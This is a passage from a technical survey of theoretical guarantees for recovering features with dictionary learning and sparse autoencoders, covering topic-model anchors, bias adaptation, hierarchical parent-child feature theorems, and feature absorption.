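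For instance, four words are enough for six topics if each topic uses a different pair of them. The result is generic, meaning it may fail for exceptional values of the nonzero entries, but these have probability zero if the values come from a continuous distribution.

If each topic uses a random set of words from a vocabulary of n words, the number of topics can be of order nᵗ, provided the number of words per topic is between order log n and order n^(1/t). For a vocabulary of 10,000 words and t = 2, the upper limit is about 100 words per topic, or 1 percent of the vocabulary. The theorem assumes exact probabilities, and the recovery method it implies is an exhaustive search.

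### Which dictionaries these results cover

None of the three main results covers overcomplete dictionaries with signed, dense columns.

| Result | More columns than dimensions | Negative entries | Dense columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor words | no | no | no |
| Alternating gradient descent from a good start | no | yes | yes |
| Persistent topics | yes | yes | no |

The anchor assumption excludes dense columns because every column must be zero at the anchors of all the others. Mixed signs are less of an obstacle. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) identifies anchors by looking for two observed variables whose rows in the correlation matrix are parallel. This test works for positive and negative entries but needs two anchors for every hidden factor. Li and Liang's method uses a pseudo-inverse that can separate the coefficients only if the columns are linearly independent,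 which rules out overcomplete dictionaries.

The persistent topic model allows negative entries because its columns need not be probabilities. However, each word comes from a single topic, whereas a sample in dictionary learning is a sum of several features. Consecutive samples would not normally consist of the same single feature.

### Anchors for a parent and its children

All three results require the matrix of average products of coefficients to be invertible. In example (c), this fails if every active coefficient is 1. Exactly one child is active whenever the parent is, so

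x_parent = x_child1 + x_child2

in every sample. Adding any vector v to the parent's column and subtracting it from both children's columns leaves the data unchanged. (Random signs would break this equation, but these models don't have them.)

In a topic model, the same thing happens if documents about the family always give equal shares to the parent and the child. The parent's anchor row is then the average of the children's anchor rows, so it is not a corner. The algorithm therefore finds both children but misses the parent, the opposite of the clustering result. The column it learns for each child is also an equal mixture of the child's topic and the parent's.

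The algorithm can recover the family once the shares vary between documents. Suppose that the parent's share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the child gets the rest, and each document contains only one child. If we ignore other topics, γ is 1/3, so the algorithm needs nine times as many documents for this family as for three topics that never appear in the same document. With that many, it finds all three, even though neither child ever occurs without its parent.

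Conditions on the samples don't allow this. *Semidefinite Programming Based Preconditioning for More Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2013) describes a version of separability for signals in which each source must be active alone at some moment. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) assumes that every feature appears in two supports that share no other feature. A child in (c) meets neither condition, and it also fails the separation condition of Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan. Varying coefficients also make the matrix invertible for the method of Li and Liang, but initialisation is a problem because they suggest using nearly pure samples as the initial columns, and a child has these only if its parent's coefficient is sometimes close to zero.

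A parent topic and its children may lack anchors. "Coltrane" is an anchor for the child only if the name has zero probability in the jazz topic. An anchor for jazz must have zero probability in the Coltrane topic, though it may still appear in every article about him because those articles also contain the jazz topic. If the columns for Coltrane and other musicians include all the general jazz vocabulary, jazz has no anchor.

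Suppose that 30 percent of the Coltrane topic consists of this vocabulary, in the same proportions as in the jazz topic, and that the other child's topic is built the same way. The word pairs are then fitted equally well by a second dictionary, in which the children's columns contain no jazz words and every document about a musician has a larger share of the jazz topic instead. The algorithm returns this dictionary because it is separable and the true one isn't. Its Coltrane column contains only the words that distinguish Coltrane from other jazz, as happened with the alternating method when the parent's and child's columns overlapped.

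## Sparse autoencoder training: a guarantee with a co-occurrence threshold

Researchers usually assume that a language model has more features than dimensions and that active features always have positive coefficients. The main results on topic models don't cover this case when the dictionary's columns are dense, and most earlier guarantees for overcomplete dictionaries need coefficients with random signs. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for this case when training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They believe it is the first proof that an SAE training algorithm recovers the features. The guarantee allows features to depend on each other up to a threshold that shrinks as the dictionary grows.

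### The conditions on the data

Chen and colleagues write n for the number of features and d for the number of dimensions. To match the earlier sections, these are m and n here, so their co-occurrence limit of 1/√n becomes 1/√m. They scale the samples so that every coefficient vector has length 1, and assume the following:

- No coefficient is negative.
- Each sample has at most k active features, and k stays constant as the dictionary grows.
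- The average coefficient of a feature, over the samples in which it is active, is at least some constant.
- The inner product of any two columns, scaled to length 1, goes to zero as the dictionary grows.
- The largest conditional co-occurrence of any two features, which they call ρ₂, is far below 1/√m.

For m = 10,000, the limit on ρ₂ is 0.01, about the same as in the clustering theorems. The limit applies in both directions, so neither feature of a pair may be active in more than 1 percent of the other's samples. If every sample contains 20 features, each feature appears with 19 others at a time, so it must co-occur with at least 1,900 different features across its samples.

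The condition also limits how common a feature can be. If a feature is active in 5 percent of samples and occurs independently of the others, it is also active in 5 percent of the samples that contain any given other feature, which is already more than the condition allows.

### Why the data determine the features

The identifiability theorem compares two dictionaries that meet these conditions and produce the same samples. For each feature of the first dictionary, the proof averages all samples that contain it. No coefficient is negative, so the feature's contributions add up, whereas random signs would cancel them. Any other feature occurs in at most a fraction ρ₂ of these samples and has a small weight in the average. Each average is therefore close to a multiple of that feature's dictionary column. In matrix terms, averaging approximately inverts the coefficient matrix.

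The second dictionary must produce the same averages. Because these averages are nearly orthogonal, the vectors of weights that express them in the second dictionary are nearly orthogonal too. The weights are nonnegative, so two of these vectors can have a small inner product only if no position has a large entry in both. The large weights therefore divide the second dictionary's features into separate groups, one for each feature of the first dictionary, and a weighted sum of each group points almost exactly along the corresponding feature.

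The theorem's definition allows a group to contain several features. Chen and colleagues use this to describe feature splitting, in which a large SAE has several units for one feature. But the proof also works with the two dictionaries exchanged, so both must have the same number of features. Every group then has exactly one member, and the conditions rule out splitting. An SAE that divides a feature between two units with nearly the same direction violates the condition on inner products. If it uses two very different directions that are always active together, it violates the limit on ρ₂.

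The limit of 1/√m comes from the bound on the other features' weights in an average. There are up to m of these weights, each at most ρ₂, so their squares add up to at most mρ₂². The limit is stricter than necessary because each sample has only k active features, so the weights add up to at most √k and their squares to at most ρ₂√k. When k is constant, the second bound goes to zero whenever ρ₂ does, however slowly. The same bound works for the inner products in the proof. Identifiability therefore seems to require only that ρ₂ goes to zero, although Chen and colleagues don't claim this.

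### Bias adaptation

Each unit of an SAE has a direction w and a bias b. For a sample y, it computes ⟨w, y⟩ + b and is active if the result is positive. In the version that Chen and colleagues study, the active units rebuild the sample from the same directions. Standard training methods keep the number of active units small by adding a penalty or by keeping only a fixed number of the largest outputs. Bias adaptation instead gives each unit a target for how often it should be active:

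1. An optimiser updates the directions to reduce the reconstruction error but leaves the biases alone.
2. Every 50 steps, the algorithm measures how often each unit was active.
3. If a unit was active more often than its target, the algorithm lowers its bias by a small fraction of its largest recent value of ⟨w, y⟩ + b.
4. If a unit was almost never active, the algorithm raises its bias so that it doesn't stay permanently inactive.

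The practical version divides the units into groups with different target activation frequencies. The main experiments used ten groups, with targets between 10 percent and 0.1 percent. According to the theory, a unit learns a feature most reliably if it activates somewhat more often than the feature occurs, so the groups help with features of different frequencies. The 2026 conference version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* calls this match neuron resonance.

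### The training theorem

The theorem covers a simpler algorithm with a single group and a fixed bias. It also assumes that the columns are independent Gaussian vectors, so features that often occur together can't have systematically similar directions.

Another simplification is that the SAE's output is scaled almost to zero. The units then have no influence on each other, because none removes a noticeable part of the sample. In each step, a unit adds to its direction a weighted sum of the samples that activate it, and rescales the result to length 1. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's column test similarly refines a direction by averaging the samples that have a large inner product with it.

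In Chen and colleagues' scaling, dictionary columns have length about √n, so ⟨w, y⟩ behaves like a standard Gaussian at a random starting direction. A bias of b then makes the unit active on a fraction f of the samples, where f is roughly exp(−b²/2). The proof shows that this remains approximately true during training, because after a few steps a unit's direction depends on only a few projections of the dictionary, and the Gaussian columns are otherwise as random as before.

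To learn a feature, a unit must start close enough to it for the feature alone to activate the unit. If the k active coefficients are equal, each is 1/√k, and the unit's inner product with the feature's column must exceed √k · |b|. A random unit meets this condition with probability about fᵏ. The theorem requires at least about m/fᵏ units so that every feature has one that starts close enough.

For equal coefficients, the activation frequency f must also lie well within the range

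1/m < f < min( m^(−(1 + 1/k)/2), n/m ).

A unit is active too rarely below this range, and above it, samples without the feature outweigh those that contain it. The theorem requires k to be at least 3 and the frequencies of any two features to differ by no more than a power of log m. Under these conditions, with high probability, each feature has a unit whose cosine similarity with it approaches 1 after a constant number of steps.

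For m = 10,000, k = 20 and 4,096 dimensions, f can be between 0.0001 and about 0.008. Even at the upper end, the theorem requires about 10⁴⁶ units. This number grows exponentially with k, which is not visible in the theorem because it treats k as a constant.

Co-occurrence matters because the samples that activate a unit also contain other features, which pull the unit's direction away from its target. The proof bounds this error, relative to the target's contribution, by ρ₂√m, so ρ₂ must again be well below 1/√m. A more general version of the theorem applies when only a fraction Q of a feature's occurrences are strong enough to activate its unit at the start. Up to logarithmic factors, ρ₂ must then be below both Q/√m and Q⁴. With Q = 0.1 and m = 10,000, the limit is 0.0001, which is lower than the 0.002 for independent features in example (a).

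### Tests of the threshold

Chen and colleagues simulated 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three active features per sample and an SAE of 2,048 units. They count a feature as recovered if some unit has an inner product of at least 0.946 with it (an angle of at most 19 degrees). The share of recovered features falls sharply as ρ₂ approaches 1/√256, or about 0.06. Below this threshold, many units are clearly aligned with a feature, but this group disappears when ρ₂ reaches it.

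The simulation agrees with the theorem, but doesn't establish that the threshold shrinks like 1/√m. That would require repeating it with different numbers of features, and the published test uses only one. The value 0.06 could also come from the number of active features. Suppose all coefficients are equal, the columns are orthogonal, and each feature's two companions are spread evenly over 32 partners, so that every conditional co-occurrence is 1/16. The average of the samples that contain a feature then lies at an angle of

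arctan √(2/16) ≈ 19 degrees

from its column, which is about the largest angle that counts as recovery. This calculation does not involve m. It explains only why a small tilt might fail the criterion, however, and not why the aligned units disappear altogether.

The width needed in practice is much smaller than the width in the theorem, which would be about 260 million units for this simulation instead of 2,048. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the output scale. At normal scale, once a unit has learned a feature, the reconstruction removes that feature from the error that drives training, so training moves other units toward something else. The theorem does not account for this interaction. In another simulation, the necessary width did grow exponentially with k, as predicted.

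They also made half of the features rarer than the rest. With a single group, recovery dropped significantly once the rare features were less than about 0.3 times as frequent as the others. With several groups, the SAE still found a good portion of the rare features when they were less than 0.1 times as frequent.

The grouped method also works on a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. An SAE with about 66,000 units trained this way reconstructed the model's activations about as well as the standard method, which keeps a fixed number of units active, and found more consistent directions across training runs. The true features are unknown, so this consistency is only indirect evidence of recovery. The theorem probably does not apply to such data. With 66,000 features, ρ₂ would have to be well below 0.4 percent, but several units in the trained SAE were active on more than 10 percent of tokens.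 If these units represent features of similar frequency, those features alone violate the condition.

### The linked pair and the family

Example (a) has a ρ₂ of 0.002, below the threshold of 0.01, but the theorem's width requirement cannot be met. In example (b), c must be well below 0.01, which corresponds to a lift of 5. In example (c), the conditional co-occurrence from child to parent is 1, a hundred times the threshold.

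For a single pair of features, the simplified training rule tolerates more co-occurrence than this. If the columns are orthogonal, the coefficients are equal, and the other features are ignored, a unit that starts near feature 1 moves to a weighted average of the samples that contain feature 1. A fraction c of those samples also contain feature 2, so the unit tilts toward feature 2's column by roughly c radians. At c = 0.1 the tilt is about 6 degrees, which would still count as recovery in the simulation. At a larger c, around 0.2 in 4,096 dimensions with k = 20, the unit tilts so far that feature 2 alone activates it, and it then keeps moving until it is halfway between the two columns.

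In the family, the same rule recovers none of the three features. A unit that starts near a child is active on that child's samples, which all contain the parent, so it moves toward the sum of the two columns. It then becomes active on the other child's samples, because they also contain the parent. A unit that starts near the parent is active on both children's samples from the start. Both units end up at the same mixture of all three columns that clustering returned for nonnegative features, with twice as much weight on the parent as on each child.

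If the coefficients are equal, many dictionaries fit the family's data, as in the topic-model setting, so no method could do better without further assumptions. If the coefficients vary, the family may be identifiable, but the theorem still excludes it. The calculation also relies on the tiny output scale. At normal scale, the part of a sample that one unit reconstructs is no longer left for the others to fit, and the result can differ.

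### Recovery under extreme sparsity

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study which SAE has the smallest reconstruction error, without analysing training. They assume that the features are independent, that each is inactive with probability S, and that no two columns of the true dictionary have a positive inner product. At most 2n columns in n dimensions can meet this last condition. The SAE has no biases. If it has at least as many units as there are features, the true dictionary minimises the error as S approaches 1. If the two numbers are equal, the true dictionary is the only minimum, up to the order of its columns.

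When a sample contains only one feature, the unit for that feature outputs the correct value. All other units have an inner product of zero or less with the sample and stay inactive, so the reconstruction is perfect.

Two active features are enough to cause errors. In one of the paper's examples, two columns point in opposite directions and their features have coefficients of 1.0 and 0.8. The contributions mostly cancel, so the SAE's activations are 0.2 and 0 even though its dictionary is correct. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* also concludes that finding the correct dictionary does not guarantee correct activations. Cui and colleagues suggest reducing such errors by giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix more features.

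As S approaches 1, samples that contain any features almost always contain only one, so dependence between features stops mattering. With 10,000 independent features, this requires each feature to occur very rarely. At a frequency of 0.00001, 200 times lower than in example (a), about 90 percent of samples are empty, but about 5 percent of the rest still contain more than one feature.

This limit removes co-occurrence only because the features are independent. If a child never occurs without its parent, every sample containing the child has both features no matter how rare the family is, so the theorem doesn't extend to example (c).

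Some other recent results on SAEs also avoid the problem of dependent features. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) takes the same limit with independent features. One proof in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measures each feature's reconstruction error when only that feature is active. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allows any combination of active features, but takes the SAE's dictionary as given and leaves open how to learn it. It proves that a sample's sparse coefficients are unique and gives conditions under which a standard greedy algorithm finds them. Peng and colleagues address correlated features directly, and their threshold for conditional co-occurrence does not shrink as the dictionary grows.

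## Parent and child features: a recovery theorem for hierarchical supports

The earlier guarantees either exclude the family in example (c) or need something extra to recover all of it, such as anchor words, a good starting dictionary or some random samples. Peng and colleagues prove a theorem specifically for such families. Their results also cover learned dictionaries with fewer columns than there are features, which are common in practice but which most of the other theorems leave out. This section therefore uses M for the true number of features and K for the number active in a sample, and m and k for the same quantities in a learned dictionary.

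### The postulate

The theory starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a language model represents a text as a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept in the text. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits this hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the representation has the form Az, where the columns of A are the directions and z contains the feature values. The second is that a linear function of the representation can read off each value. Linear readout requires many more dimensions than nonlinear methods do. With 10,000 features, 20 of them active, and ignoring constants, the paper's lower and upper bounds for linear readout are 830 and 3,700 dimensions, while about 120 are enough for nonlinear methods.

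Peng and colleagues assume only that some function, possibly nonlinear, can recover z. Their postulate is that every possible text has a representation Az, where

- the columns of A have length 1,
- z has at most K nonzero entries, none of them negative, and
- ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries, for a fixed γ > 0.

The third condition is the lower bound in RIP, and it ensures that the representation determines z. It also rules out features with opposite directions. If positive and negative sentiment had the columns a and −a, they would sum to zero. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes such pairs as an obstacle for SAEs, whose units usually can't have negative outputs and so need two opposite columns for one axis.

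### Uniqueness across dictionary sizes

The first theorem requires the features to be rich, meaning that for every set of K features, no finite number of smaller subspaces contains all the coefficient vectors that the possible texts produce for that set. Every combination of K features must therefore be possible, though it may be extremely rare.

Now take another dictionary that meets the same conditions for its own m and k and reconstructs every text exactly. Theorem 1 concludes that it must be the true dictionary, up to the order of its columns, if it satisfies any one of the following:

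- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

The true dictionary doesn't satisfy the second or third condition, so no dictionary can. No sparser dictionary exists, and a smaller one must use at least 2K features for some texts. Most earlier deterministic uniqueness theorems compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

The proof first shows that the span of any K true columns lies within the span of some k columns of the other dictionary. This follows from richness, because finitely many smaller subspaces could not cover all the coefficient vectors. If the sizes are equal, two sets of K features that share only feature i single out one column on the line of aᵢ. For smaller dictionaries, the proof links each true column to the other dictionary's columns that represent it. If k is below 2K, a variant of Hall's marriage theorem matches every true column to a different column of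 the other dictionary, so m can't be less than M.

The factor of two is the best possible in general. If each true column is a rescaled sum of two vectors from a smaller orthonormal set, that smaller set reconstructs everything with at most 2K active features. (The pairs must form a graph without short cycles, or the third condition of the postulate fails.) Typical directions have no such structure. For almost every choice of A in n dimensions, Peng and colleagues prove that

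k ≥ 1 + (n − 1)(M − m)/M,

provided m is larger than n. With 10,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary with 1 percent fewer columns needs at least 42 active features for some texts, and one with 10 percent fewer needs at least 411.

### Dictionaries with too few columns

An SAE doesn't reconstruct every text exactly, and nobody knows how many features a language model has. Theorem 2 addresses both problems. It concerns a distribution of texts and any dictionary with m columns and k = K whose average squared error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Richness is no longer necessary, but the distribution must be regular:

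- Every text has exactly K active features.
- Whenever feature i is active, any given other feature is inactive with probability at least ρ.
- Given the support, the coefficients have a joint density on (0, 1)ᴷ that stays between two positive constants.

Let pᵢ be the frequency of feature i and T(m) the sum of the frequencies of all features except the m most frequent. For every η < 1, the theorem gives a constant C, independent of m and M, such that the dictionary recovers every feature with

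pᵢ ≥ C · T(m).

Recovery here has two meanings. Direction recovery means that some learned column has an inner product above η with aᵢ. Activation recovery means that some learned unit, with a suitable threshold, is active on nearly the same texts as feature i, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above η.

T(m) appears because one possible dictionary keeps the m most frequent true columns. Its error is at most K · T(m), so the error of any near-optimal dictionary is at most a constant times K · T(m). If a feature is much more frequent than T(m), such a dictionary must accurately reconstruct most texts that contain it.

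Suppose the frequencies follow a power law, with the i-th most frequent feature having a frequency proportional to i^(−α) for some α > 1. T(m) is then at most about m^(1−α)/(α − 1) in the same units, and the condition becomes

i ≤ ((α − 1)/C)^(1/α) · m^(1−1/α).

If we ignore the constant factor, a dictionary with 10,000 columns recovers the 22 most frequent features for α = 1.5, the 100 most frequent for α = 2 and the 464 most frequent for α = 3. The share of columns covered by the guarantee shrinks as the dictionary grows. For α of 1 or less, the tail grows without limit as M increases, and the theorem gives no guarantee independent of M.

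When all features are equally frequent, as in example (a), even one missing column makes T(m) as large as any feature's frequency. The theorem then guarantees nothing unless the dictionary has all M columns. With all M columns, the smallest possible error is zero, so a near-optimal dictionary has to be perfect.

The constant C is also larger than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for K = 20, according to the formulas in the proof, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an SAE of realistic size. Its value is the qualitative prediction that frequent features should survive in small dictionaries. Peng and colleagues consider the bound far from tight.

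### How the proof isolates a feature

The proof has three main steps:

1. It calls a support good if the dictionary reconstructs the texts with that support accurately. Since the total error is small, bad supports are rare.
2. For every good support S, it finds K learned columns whose span is close to the span of the true columns in S. This is difficult because different texts with the same support could use different learned columns. The lower half of RIP prevents the learned columns from changing too abruptly between nearby texts, so the proof can shrink a region of texts step by step until all of them use the same K columns.
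3. It intersects the good supports that contain feature i. If only i is common to all of them, only one learned column is common to the matching learned supports, and it is close to aᵢ.

Step 3 uses the limit on dependence. For every other feature j, at least one good support must contain i but not j. Texts with i but not j have a total probability of at least ρpᵢ, so such a support exists if the bad supports have a total probability below ρpᵢ.

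In example (b), ρ is 1 − c, so the theorem allows any c below 1. It requires positive, continuously distributed feature values and supports of fixed size. C grows at most in proportion to 1/ρ. The argument for feature i uses only pairs that include i, so a linked pair weakens the guarantee only for its own two features. The number of partners doesn't matter, unlike in clustering and bias adaptation, because the intersection removes other features one at a time.

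For a child in example (c), ρ is 0, and the intersection in step 3 leaves two features, the child and its parent, instead of one.

### The theorem for families

Theorem 3 replaces the second regularity condition with a model of hierarchical supports. There are N families, each with one parent and two children, so M = 3N. A hierarchical regular distribution has the following properties:

- Each text activates exactly L families.
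- An active family contributes its parent and exactly one of its children, so K = 2L.
- Whenever one family is active, any given other family is inactive with probability at least ρ.
- For every possible set of active families, each child of an active family has a probability of at least κ of being the active one, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2.
- Given the support, the K coefficients have a joint density between two positive constants on (0, 1)ᴷ.

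The choices of children in different families may depend on each other, and so may the coefficients.

Let pᵢ now be the frequency of the parent in family i, and T(n) the total frequency of all parents beyond the n most frequent. A near-optimal dictionary with m columns then recovers the activations of all three features in every family with

pᵢ ≥ C · T(⌊m/3⌋).

The proof again intersects good supports. The supports that contain the parent have only the parent in common, because each child is absent from some of them, and this gives one learned column. The supports that contain a given child have the parent and that child in common, which gives two learned columns. One is the parent's, so the other must be the child's. C grows at most in proportion to 1/(κρ), so a child that appears with its parent in one text out of a thousand makes the guarantee for its family much weaker.

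The family in example (c) has this structure, with κ = 1/2. The theorem formally requires every feature to belong to such a family, but the same intersections work if the remaining features stand alone. The density condition requires all combinations of parent and child coefficients to occur, which rules out the ambiguity that arises when every active coefficient is 1.

Real hierarchies are less orderly than this model. A text may mention both John Coltrane and Miles Davis, which activates two children of jazz, or discuss jazz without mentioning any of the musicians who have their own features. Jazz is also a child of music, but the theorem covers only two levels. Peng and colleagues say the theorem can be extended to more than two children.

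### Why the theorem does not promise directions

Unlike Theorem 2, Theorem 3 promises activation recovery only. Let x_p and x_c be the coefficients of a parent and a child, with columns a_p and a_c. For any number λ,

x_p a_p + x_c a_c = (x_p + λx_c) a_p + x_c (a_c − λa_p),

because the two terms with λ cancel. The right side uses the same column for the parent but replaces the child's column with a_c − λa_p. If λ is positive, the new coefficients are still nonnegative. The child's coefficient hasn't changed, and the parent's new coefficient is positive exactly when x_p is, since x_c can be positive only when x_p is too. Both dictionaries therefore reconstruct every text equally well, with the same features active. For two features that sometimes occur apart, this would fail, because a text with the child alone would then need the parent's unit as well.

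If a_p and a_c are orthogonal, the new child column has an inner product of 1/√(1 + λ²) with the true one after rescaling, or 0.71 for λ = 1. Only the third condition of the postulate, which the learned dictionary must also meet, limits λ. With γ = 0.5, the learned column can be up to 49 degrees from the true one. The proof's intersection step does determine the parent's direction up to sign, although the theorem does not state this.

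Two earlier results follow the same pattern. When the parent's and child's columns had inner product h, the alternating method learned the part of the child's column orthogonal to the parent's, which is the solution with λ = h. The anchor-word algorithm removed the jazz vocabulary from the Coltrane topic, which corresponds to λ = 0.3.

A negative λ would add some of the parent's direction to the child's column. The parent's new coefficient would then be negative whenever the child's coefficient was large enough compared with the parent's, and the density condition guarantees that this happens. But if all active coefficients are 1, λ = −1 makes the parent's new coefficient exactly zero whenever the child is active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this outcome feature absorption.

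Reconstruction error is the same for every λ, so it cannot determine the direction. Assuming that the parent's and child's coefficients are independent given the support could determine it, because λ = 0 would then be the only choice that leaves them uncorrelated. Theorem 3, however, allows the coefficients to depend on each other.

### What training would have to achieve

The theorems give no algorithm, running time or number of samples for finding a near-optimal dictionary, and the task could be computationally hard. They require k = K, but nobody knows K for a real model. They also require the learned dictionary to satisfy the lower half of RIP, which standard SAE training does not enforce.

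Another gap is that the theorems compare the learned dictionary with the best one whose coefficients may come from any function of the representation, but an SAE computes its coefficients with a single matrix multiplication and then keeps the largest outputs. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a nonlinearity to a linear readout doesn't significantly increase the number of features it can handle. The postulate could therefore hold even if no SAE can read the coefficients accurately from the representation.

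Peng and colleagues first proved narrower versions of the theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions. They also provide formal proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on simulated data, where the true features are known. The data had 512 dimensions, eight active features per sample and power-law weights. One version had 4,096 unrelated features and the other had 1,024 families of three. The SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees. Because of the ambiguity in λ, the researchers removed the parent's direction from both the true and the learned column before judging whether an SAE had found a child's direction.

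In the simulated families, with α = 1.6 and the correct k, between 92 and 99 percent of units had a match with similar activations in every larger SAE. The share that had a match with a similar direction in every larger SAE was 61.5 percent for SAEs with 128 units and rose to 91.8 percent for those with 2,048. This gap is consistent with activations being easier to recover than directions, but it could also arise because small SAEs mix the columns of a family.

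### Persistence across sizes and datasets

Theorem 2 implies that the most frequent features should appear in small SAEs and remain in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models, gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions), which each turn a whole text into a single vector. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units, doubling the size each time. The number of active units per text rose from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest.

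They called a direction persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. For SAEs with 4,096 units, 72.6 percent of the Gemini directions and 69.4 percent of the Nemotron directions were persistent. When directions were matched by similarity of activations instead, the shares were 59.7 and 66.4 percent. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* had reported for two smaller language models that larger SAEs learn some features similar to those in smaller SAEs and some that are entirely new.

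The theorem does not predict a specific percentage, so 70 percent neither confirms nor refutes it. Pairs of Gemini SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared 87.0 percent of their directions at 4,096 units and 54.5 percent at 32,768. At the larger size, 48.5 percent of directions persisted, so most of the missing matches could come from variation between runs rather than from the change in size.

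A more specific prediction is that frequent features should persist more often than rare ones. They did, especially in larger SAEs. In SAEs with 16,384 or more units, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 percent of the time. But frequent features also provide more training data, so other explanations of SAE training might predict the same pattern.

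The second test compared SAEs with 16,384 units trained on five different mixtures of the datasets. Between 26 and 59 percent of directions had a match in another SAE. For principal component analysis, which finds directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15 percent, with a median of 1 percent. So similarities in the data's overall variance are unlikely to fully explain the shared SAE directions. But the full mixture includes the other four, so some comparisons involve overlapping data.

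Agreement between SAEs also can't establish that a shared direction is a true feature. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* defines identifiability as agreement between independent training runs, partly because researchers can measure it without knowing the true features. But if every run learns the same mixture of a parent and its children, the runs agree on a wrong direction. It is somewhat stronger evidence if the direction persists in larger SAEs, since a larger SAE has room to separate such a mixture.

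*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* also predicts that SAEs trained on different embedding models should share features. This prediction further assumes that both models represent the same features in different directions. In the published comparison, about 11,000 of the 131,072 units in the largest Gemini SAE matched a unit in the Nemotron SAE with an activation correlation of at least 0.7.

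### Parents that disappear and return

The third prediction is that large SAEs will recover both parents and children. To test it, Peng and colleagues used categories with known labels: the first one or two letters of a word, the country and continent of a city, and the biological classification of a species. For each category, they chose the unit and threshold with the best F1 score on half of the data and measured the score on the other half. The average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 units for every level of all three hierarchies.

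These labels provide an independent standard, which the persistence tests lack. But they test only activation recovery, and a larger SAE has more units from which to choose the best one. In the geographical test, no SAE reliably detected a city's continent until the embedded text included the question of which continent the city was in. The test for countries used a different question, so the two tests did not measure parent and child on the same texts.

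In some cases, a parent's score fell and then rose again as the SAEs grew. The table shows, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words that activated the best Gemini unit for "starts with a".

| Units in the SAE | Active units per text | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

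In the middle row, most words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as" activated separate units instead, whose directions combined the parent with one child.

Peng and colleagues explain this with a parent feature for pets and child features for cats and dogs, all with active coefficients of 1 and orthogonal columns. If the SAE has only one unit for the family, the best direction is

(2a_pet + a_cat + a_dog)/√6,

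the same mixture that clustering produced for nonnegative features. This unit is active for every pet. With two units, the best directions are (a_pet + a_cat)/√2 and (a_pet + a_dog)/√2, and no unit is active for all pets. Only with three units can the SAE have a separate one for the parent.

In this simplified case, two units can reconstruct every sample perfectly with one active at a time instead of two, so a third would not improve the SAE's reconstruction or sparsity. The third unit becomes useful when the parent and child coefficients vary separately, as the density condition requires. Even then, merging parent and child can help an SAE that is limited to a few active units per text.

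The dip seems to reflect the limit on active units more than the size of the SAE, because it disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active units per text, as in the largest ones. Theorem 3 assumes the correct number of active units at every size, so a dip at 32 active units does not directly test it. The return of the parent at 131,072 units agrees with the theorem, but the number of active units had also increased by then.

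### Hierarchies in one autoencoder

Peng and colleagues also searched the largest Gemini SAE for hierarchies without using labels. They counted one unit as the parent of another if the parent was active in at least about 70 percent of the child's texts, the child was active in at most half of the parent's texts, and the lift was at least 5. After removing links that skipped a level, they had 114,762 parent-child pairs, including those in the Coltrane chain.

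The criterion is looser than the definition in Theorem 3, under which a child never occurs without its parent. If a child occurs alone in 30 percent of its texts, the pair meets the condition of Theorem 2 with ρ = 0.3, and its directions may also be recoverable. The count does not show how many pairs are strict, and neither do the units, because only the 128 largest activations are kept for each text. A weakly active parent may fall below that cutoff even if the underlying hierarchy has no exceptions.

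Either way, the dependence is far stronger than the 1 percent or so that the clustering theorems and the guarantee for bias adaptation allow.

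## Correlated and hierarchical features in trained sparse autoencoders

Peng and colleagues' theorem on parent and child features applies to dictionaries that reconstruct the data almost as well as possible with the correct number of active units. People who train SAEs on language models don't know that number, and many also penalise activity. The number of active units and the penalty both affect how an SAE handles features that occur together.

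### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues first reported feature absorption in 2024. In feature absorption, a parent feature's unit is inactive wherever a child feature's unit already supplies the parent's direction. For example, one SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B has a unit that seems to detect words starting with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short". Another unit, which responds to variants of "short", has a small component along the "starts with S" direction and is active strongly enough to compensate. When the researchers set this second unit to zero, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply. After they removed the S component from the unit, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

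A small example shows why training rewards this. Suppose a parent is active in 25 percent of samples and a child in 5 percent, always together with the parent. Their columns a_p and a_c are orthogonal, and all active coefficients are 1. Two dictionaries then reconstruct every sample exactly:

| Column of the child's unit | Parent alone | Parent and child | Average total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
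| a_c | parent's unit at 1 | both units at 1 | 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 |
| a_c + a_p | parent's unit at 1 | child's unit at 1 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |

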